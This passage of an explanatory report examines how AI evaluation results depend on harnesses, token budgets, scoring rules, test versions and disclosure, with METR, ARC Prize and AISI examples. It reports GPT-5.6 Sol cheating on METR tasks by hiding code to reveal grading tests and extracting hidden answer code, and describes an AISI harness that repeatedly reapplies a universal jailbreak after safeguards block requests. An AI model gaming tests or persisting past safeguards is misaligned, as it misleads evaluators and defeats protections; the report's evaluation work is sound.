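| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published both sets of results on the same day, with headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% that come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter raises the score by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. The effort setting also matters more in the Standard harness, where scores range over 45 points, than in the Provider Adapter, where they range over about 3, partly because they have almost no room left to rise. A result labeled only "GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore be anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%.

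News coverage made matters worse by comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW explains that the lower score came from the Standard harness and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement but leaves more than a third of the benchmark unsolved.

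OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use these settings, because they match its own products.

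OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is specific enough for others to check, and ARC Prize later found a large effect with Astra too. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions, and that a shared interface makes comparisons between developers consistent. Both arguments are reasonable, and they concern different claims. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows results from both harnesses, and ARC Prize has promised to label each one.

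### The request to use Codex

OpenAI asks capability evaluators to treat Codex as a "common floor" for its models. They may use any harness, but should run at least a baseline through the agent software that customers are likely to use. This is meant to keep evaluators from testing a model in a bare interface and reporting that it can't do something customers see it do every day, which the ARC-AGI-3 results show is a real risk.

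The evidence that Codex itself would help is weaker. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two developer-built harnesses with METR's own, which include ReAct, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, which consults an advisor before each action. Neither Claude Code nor Codex seemed to outperform METR's defaults for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5, the model tested with Codex, is now more than a year behind the newest, and features such as condensing the history may matter more for newer models on longer tasks.

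A developer's harness can also lower a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of Claude Code with the benchmark's own agent on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Code was cheaper for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

Evaluators should probably agree to OpenAI's request if they can run Codex in addition to their own harness. If the model scores much higher with Codex, they learn that their harness was holding it back. If it scores lower, they have lost some time, which can matter because METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full time-horizon evaluation and some evaluators get a week or less with a model. A team short of time could run Codex on a random sample of the tasks.

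OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. This is harder to accept when the agents come from different companies, because OpenAI develops Codex alongside its own models, and a rival's model may do worse in it for reasons unrelated to its ability. Evaluators could instead run both models in both companies' harnesses and publish all four scores.

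Testing several harnesses and reporting the best score tends to overstate performance, because the evaluator favors whichever harness was luckier. Suppose two harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The higher score will be almost 3 points too high on average. To avoid this, the International Network's guidance has evaluators experiment on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and use the rest only for the final score. METR similarly chooses a harness on a small development set before it runs the main test.

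### Budgets and attackers

The token budget can change a score as much as the harness can. In the UK AISI test described earlier, a tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The score was still rising, so it was only a lower bound on what the model could do. When this happens, OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the score as a lower bound and include the expected cost per success.

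Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, and in 32% with a limit of 100 million. If it always uses all the tokens allowed, a success takes 50 million tokens on average at the lower limit and about 313 million at the higher one. An attacker who can try repeatedly would prefer the lower limit despite its lower success rate, while a defender who gets only one chance to repair a system would prefer the higher limit.

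Evaluators testing safeguards have to describe the attacker's tools as well as the budget. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it used Codex to build a custom harness around its universal jailbreak. The harness inserted the attack pattern into each exchange and kept using it after the safeguards blocked a request. Another team with the same jailbreak but without the harness might have succeeded less often and concluded that the safeguards were stronger. To compare two versions of a safeguard, evaluators need to give attackers the same time, information and software against both. They could share the software with the next team under a confidentiality agreement.

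### When the model cheats

Evaluators who keep the scoring rule constant must still choose which rule to use. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent would complete in half of its attempts. METR runs each task six times, fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated cheating.

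METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in ReAct.

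| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

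The standard method is still right for comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models, because METR treated them the same way. But it penalises a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs far more than one that rarely cheats, so the comparison combines ability with honesty. The results also depend on how much cheating METR catches, so better detection would lower scores under the same rule. METR flags suspicious runs with keyword searches and language models, and then people review them. METR also believes that the wording of the harness's prompts and the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a new harness could change the score too.

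Publishing the alternatives, as METR did, lets readers see how much the result depends on this choice. In a smaller example that OpenAI cites, METR's review of GPT-5.4's runs reduced an estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6. If an evaluator published only the final figure, readers couldn't compare it with one from a team that hadn't reviewed its runs.

### How METR changed its own test

Evaluators sometimes have to change a test because models have become too capable for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes two changes METR made together in January. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and it revised 53 others. The new set has 31 tasks that take a human at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to UK AISI's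 Inspect.

METR then retested 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, so that their scores would be on the same scale as those of new models. Some of the others were no longer available, some very old ones would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

| Model | Old estimate, minutes | New estimate, minutes | Change |
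|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new estimates are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old scale and 59 times on the new one. Dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one gives 25, which isn't correct on either scale. METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, for models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

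METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. It considers the new set better and the change worthwhile. The estimates remain imprecise (the new interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes), and most of the new figures fall within the old intervals. Even so, the trend changed noticeably. If METR had tested only new models on the new tasks, readers would not have known why.

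METR tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks only in the old software, because both models became unavailable before it could test them in the new software. Evaluators who plan to change a test should therefore run the new version on old models while those models are still available.

### A bridge run on Pellwright

Suppose one evaluator tests Pellwright's August snapshot in the evaluator's own simple harness, Harness 1, and finds a 40% success rate. Another tests the September snapshot in Osmere's harness, Harness 2, and finds 55%. Both use the same 200 tasks, five attempts per task and the same scoring. As with the imaginary model Q, two things changed between the runs, here the snapshot and the harness, so the evaluators can't attribute the 15-point gap to the new weights alone.

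Each evaluator then does one more run. The first tests the September snapshot in Harness 1, and the second tests the August snapshot in Harness 2.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Effect of Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August snapshot | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| September snapshot | 43% | 55% | +12 points |
| Effect of the new snapshot | +3 points | +5 points | |

If the evaluators change the snapshot first, the score rises from 40% to 43%, and changing the harness then raises it to 55%. The snapshot accounts for 3 points and the harness for 12. If they change the harness first, the score rises from 40% to 50% and then to 55%, so the harness accounts for 10 points and the snapshot for 5. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new snapshot gains 2 points more in Harness 2 than in Harness 1, and those 2 points can't be attributed to either change alone.

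Three of the four scores would have given the evaluators only one of these answers. With all four, they can report that the new snapshot is 3 points better in Harness 1 and 5 points better in Harness 2. If they need a single figure for each effect, they can average the two differences and say so, which gives 4 points for the snapshot and 11 for the harness. For a customer who uses Pellwright in Osmere's harness, the relevant figure is the 5-point improvement, not the average.

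The evaluators also have to allow for chance. If they treat the 1,000 attempts behind each score as independent, the 95% interval for the 3-point gain runs from about −1 to 7, and for the 5-point gain from about 1 to 9. The first evaluator might report no significant difference after the update, and the second a significant improvement. But the 2-point difference between their findings has an interval from −4 to 8, so the two teams have no good evidence that they disagree. Five attempts at one task are also not fully independent, and if the evaluators want to generalise to other software faults, they need wider intervals that reflect the choice of tasks.

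METR's published figures for three models allow the same comparison between old and new tasks and between Vivaria and Inspect. The effect of the order is clearest for OpenAI's o3.

| o3's time horizon, minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The estimate rises by 25 minutes from the top left to the bottom right. Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and then changing the software adds 3. Changing the software first removes 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. Much of this variation may be noise, since the interval for the lowest of the four estimates runs from 39 to 150 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all four estimates fall between 56 and 59 minutes.

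METR also compared success rates task by task, which is more sensitive than comparing two overall estimates because the difficulty of each task cancels out. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria, and three other models showed no significant difference. METR infers that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. It concluded that the software caused a relatively small share of the overall changes. Pellwright's evaluators could compare their results in the same way because they used the same 200 tasks throughout.

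### Ten attempts on a simulated network

Some tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated network that AISI uses to test whether AI agents can carry out a complete cyberattack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the attack as 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed it in 6 of 10.

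The success rate doubled, but ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one is better. According to Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, randomly dividing the 20 attempts into two groups of ten would split the 9 successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

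The checkpoints may still differ in capability. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the older one and from 26% to 88% for the newer one, so the data are compatible with a huge improvement or none. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Those three successes are strong evidence that the model can complete the attack under those conditions, since even one would show that, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it has improved.

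The published figures for GPT-5.5 on the same network also differ. The Decoder's account of AISI's first report gives 2 successes in 10 attempts, and AISI's later comparison gives 3 in 10. The reason is unclear, but AISI could have run ten new attempts, tested another checkpoint, changed the budget or corrected the score of one attempt. Readers could combine new attempts with the old ones to get 5 successes in 20, whereas a corrected score would replace the old result. If the two figures come from separate samples, chance could easily explain the difference. Readers would know which figure to use if AISI explained the change in a change log for the evaluation.

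### Version numbers for evaluations

The International Network recommends numbering versions of evaluations with the same three-part scheme that Osmere adapted for its system description. Evaluators should also save the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the inference settings and the scoring configuration with each result. They should label each log as a debugging, development or final run so that no one later mistakes a promising trial run for the official result.

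METR's change from version 1.0 to 1.1 shows how hard it is to choose the right version number. The Network treats additions and adjustments as minor changes, and METR mainly added and adjusted tasks. But the estimates moved by as much as 57%, and a reader who sees 1.0 become 1.1 may assume the scores are still directly comparable. A better rule would be to raise the major number whenever they are not.

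Small corrections need version numbers too. The dated list of updates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR corrected a calculation mistake on 3 March 2026. The current version is still called 1.1, so anyone citing a 1.1 figure should also say whether it comes from before or after that date. The page's answers to common questions give GPT-5's time horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches the version 1.0 estimate, but METR's January figure under version 1.1 was more than an hour longer.

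### A shared format for results

Version numbers help only if people who copy the scores copy the version numbers too. Batzner and colleagues report that the model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. The scores came from different evaluation harnesses, but in a table that listed only the model, the benchmark and the score, one would look like an error.

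Every Eval Ever, the format that Batzner and colleagues propose, stores each run as a structured file. The file records who ran the evaluation and whether they developed the model. It also records the model, how the evaluators accessed it, the settings, and the results, including whether a higher score is better. An optional companion file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores. Converters can create these files from the logs of Inspect and two other common evaluation tools.

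Contributors can leave fields blank, so the collection can include poorly documented old results. Nobody can change a record once the project accepts it. Contributors correct mistakes by filing a separate correction or retraction, so the original stays visible. Each run also has its own identifier, so two conflicting results for one model can both remain in the collection. For GPT-5.5 on AISI's network, readers could use such records to check whether the 2 and the 3 came from the same run.

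Comparing individual answers can reveal causes that total scores don't show. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 tests on three models and compared their scores with the official results question by question. In one test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while their own run produced actual answers with low scores. In another, the same recipe had selected different questions because the order of the data had changed. The format made these differences visible, but it wasn't always enough to identify the cause when details of how the model was served were missing.

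Most records lack those details. In 98% of the results in the collection, the company or platform that served the model is unknown or missing. A few large sources could dominate that figure, so Batzner and colleagues also gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight. With that weighting, 27% of results name the platform and 23% give the temperature. The record format also has no main section for safeguards. Evaluators could put the version number and hash of a system description in the format's field for additional details.

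### What evaluation reports leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) presents a public display built on this collection. For each result, an Evaluation Card shows who reported it, which information is missing and whether other reports conflict with it. The card also traces the score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring method used. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the model's accuracy on one set of advanced problems.

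Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The earlier finding that about 3% of scores have complete documentation of the setup rests on a quite lenient standard. For ordinary tests, the documentation needs to include only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it must also include the harness, the plan and the limits on the run, and no agent result included the plan or the limits. The typical benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

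Developers documented their settings less well than outsiders did. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may exist in papers or logs that were never added to the collection, so these figures may understate what evaluators recorded.

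Independent confirmation is also rare. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. These groups are a small and probably unusual part of the collection, and the threshold takes no account of chance, so this doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong. If a model has an 83% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than 5 points about 30% of the time. The cards are most useful for finding disagreements worth investigating.

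### Disclosure and its limits

In its guidance, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks almost all evaluators to publish confidence intervals. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 is not good evidence that the rival is better. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. If the models scored 830 and 870 on 1,000 questions, their intervals would still overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.01. Evaluators who compare two systems should therefore publish an interval for the difference.

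A confidence interval of this kind reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of harness or scoring rule, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. ISED also wants evaluators to state the purpose of the test, explain their methods, disclose their relationship with the developer and say how far people checked any automatic scoring. A public record for the Pellwright bridge run might look like this.

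| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison of two Pellwright versions in two harnesses |
| Evaluation | Repair test 2.1.0: 200 tasks, five attempts at each |
| Systems | Pellwright system descriptions 2.0.0 and 3.0.0 |
| Harnesses | Harness 1, version 1.4.0; Osmere Agent 3.2 |
| Budget | 2 million tokens per attempt in every run |
| Scoring | Hidden tests; confirmed cheating counts as failure; 14 of 4,000 attempts affected |
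| August results | 40% (37–43%) in Harness 1; 50% (47–53%) in Harness 2 |
| September results | 43% (40–46%) in Harness 1; 55% (52–58%) in Harness 2 |
| Withheld | 180 of the 200 tasks, to keep them out of training data |
| Interests | Osmere gave both evaluators free access and checked the draft for factual errors |

With this record and only 20 of Pellwright's 200 tasks, another evaluator can check the method but can't repeat the result. ISED still recommends withholding part of a test to keep it out of training data, and says that only withholding a large share reduces the risk substantially. It also advises against publishing dangerous material or working attacks. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, such as the government institutes in the International Network, could hold private test sets and run them. Evaluators would then get comparable scores without receiving the questions, though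 they would have to trust the institute's setup.

ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. If a template requires only a score at 2 million tokens, a developer can tune its system to do well at that limit. A template could require a fixed set of core fields, such as the system description, evaluation version, budget, scoring rule and uncertainty, and still let evaluators add a second budget or an unfamiliar harness.
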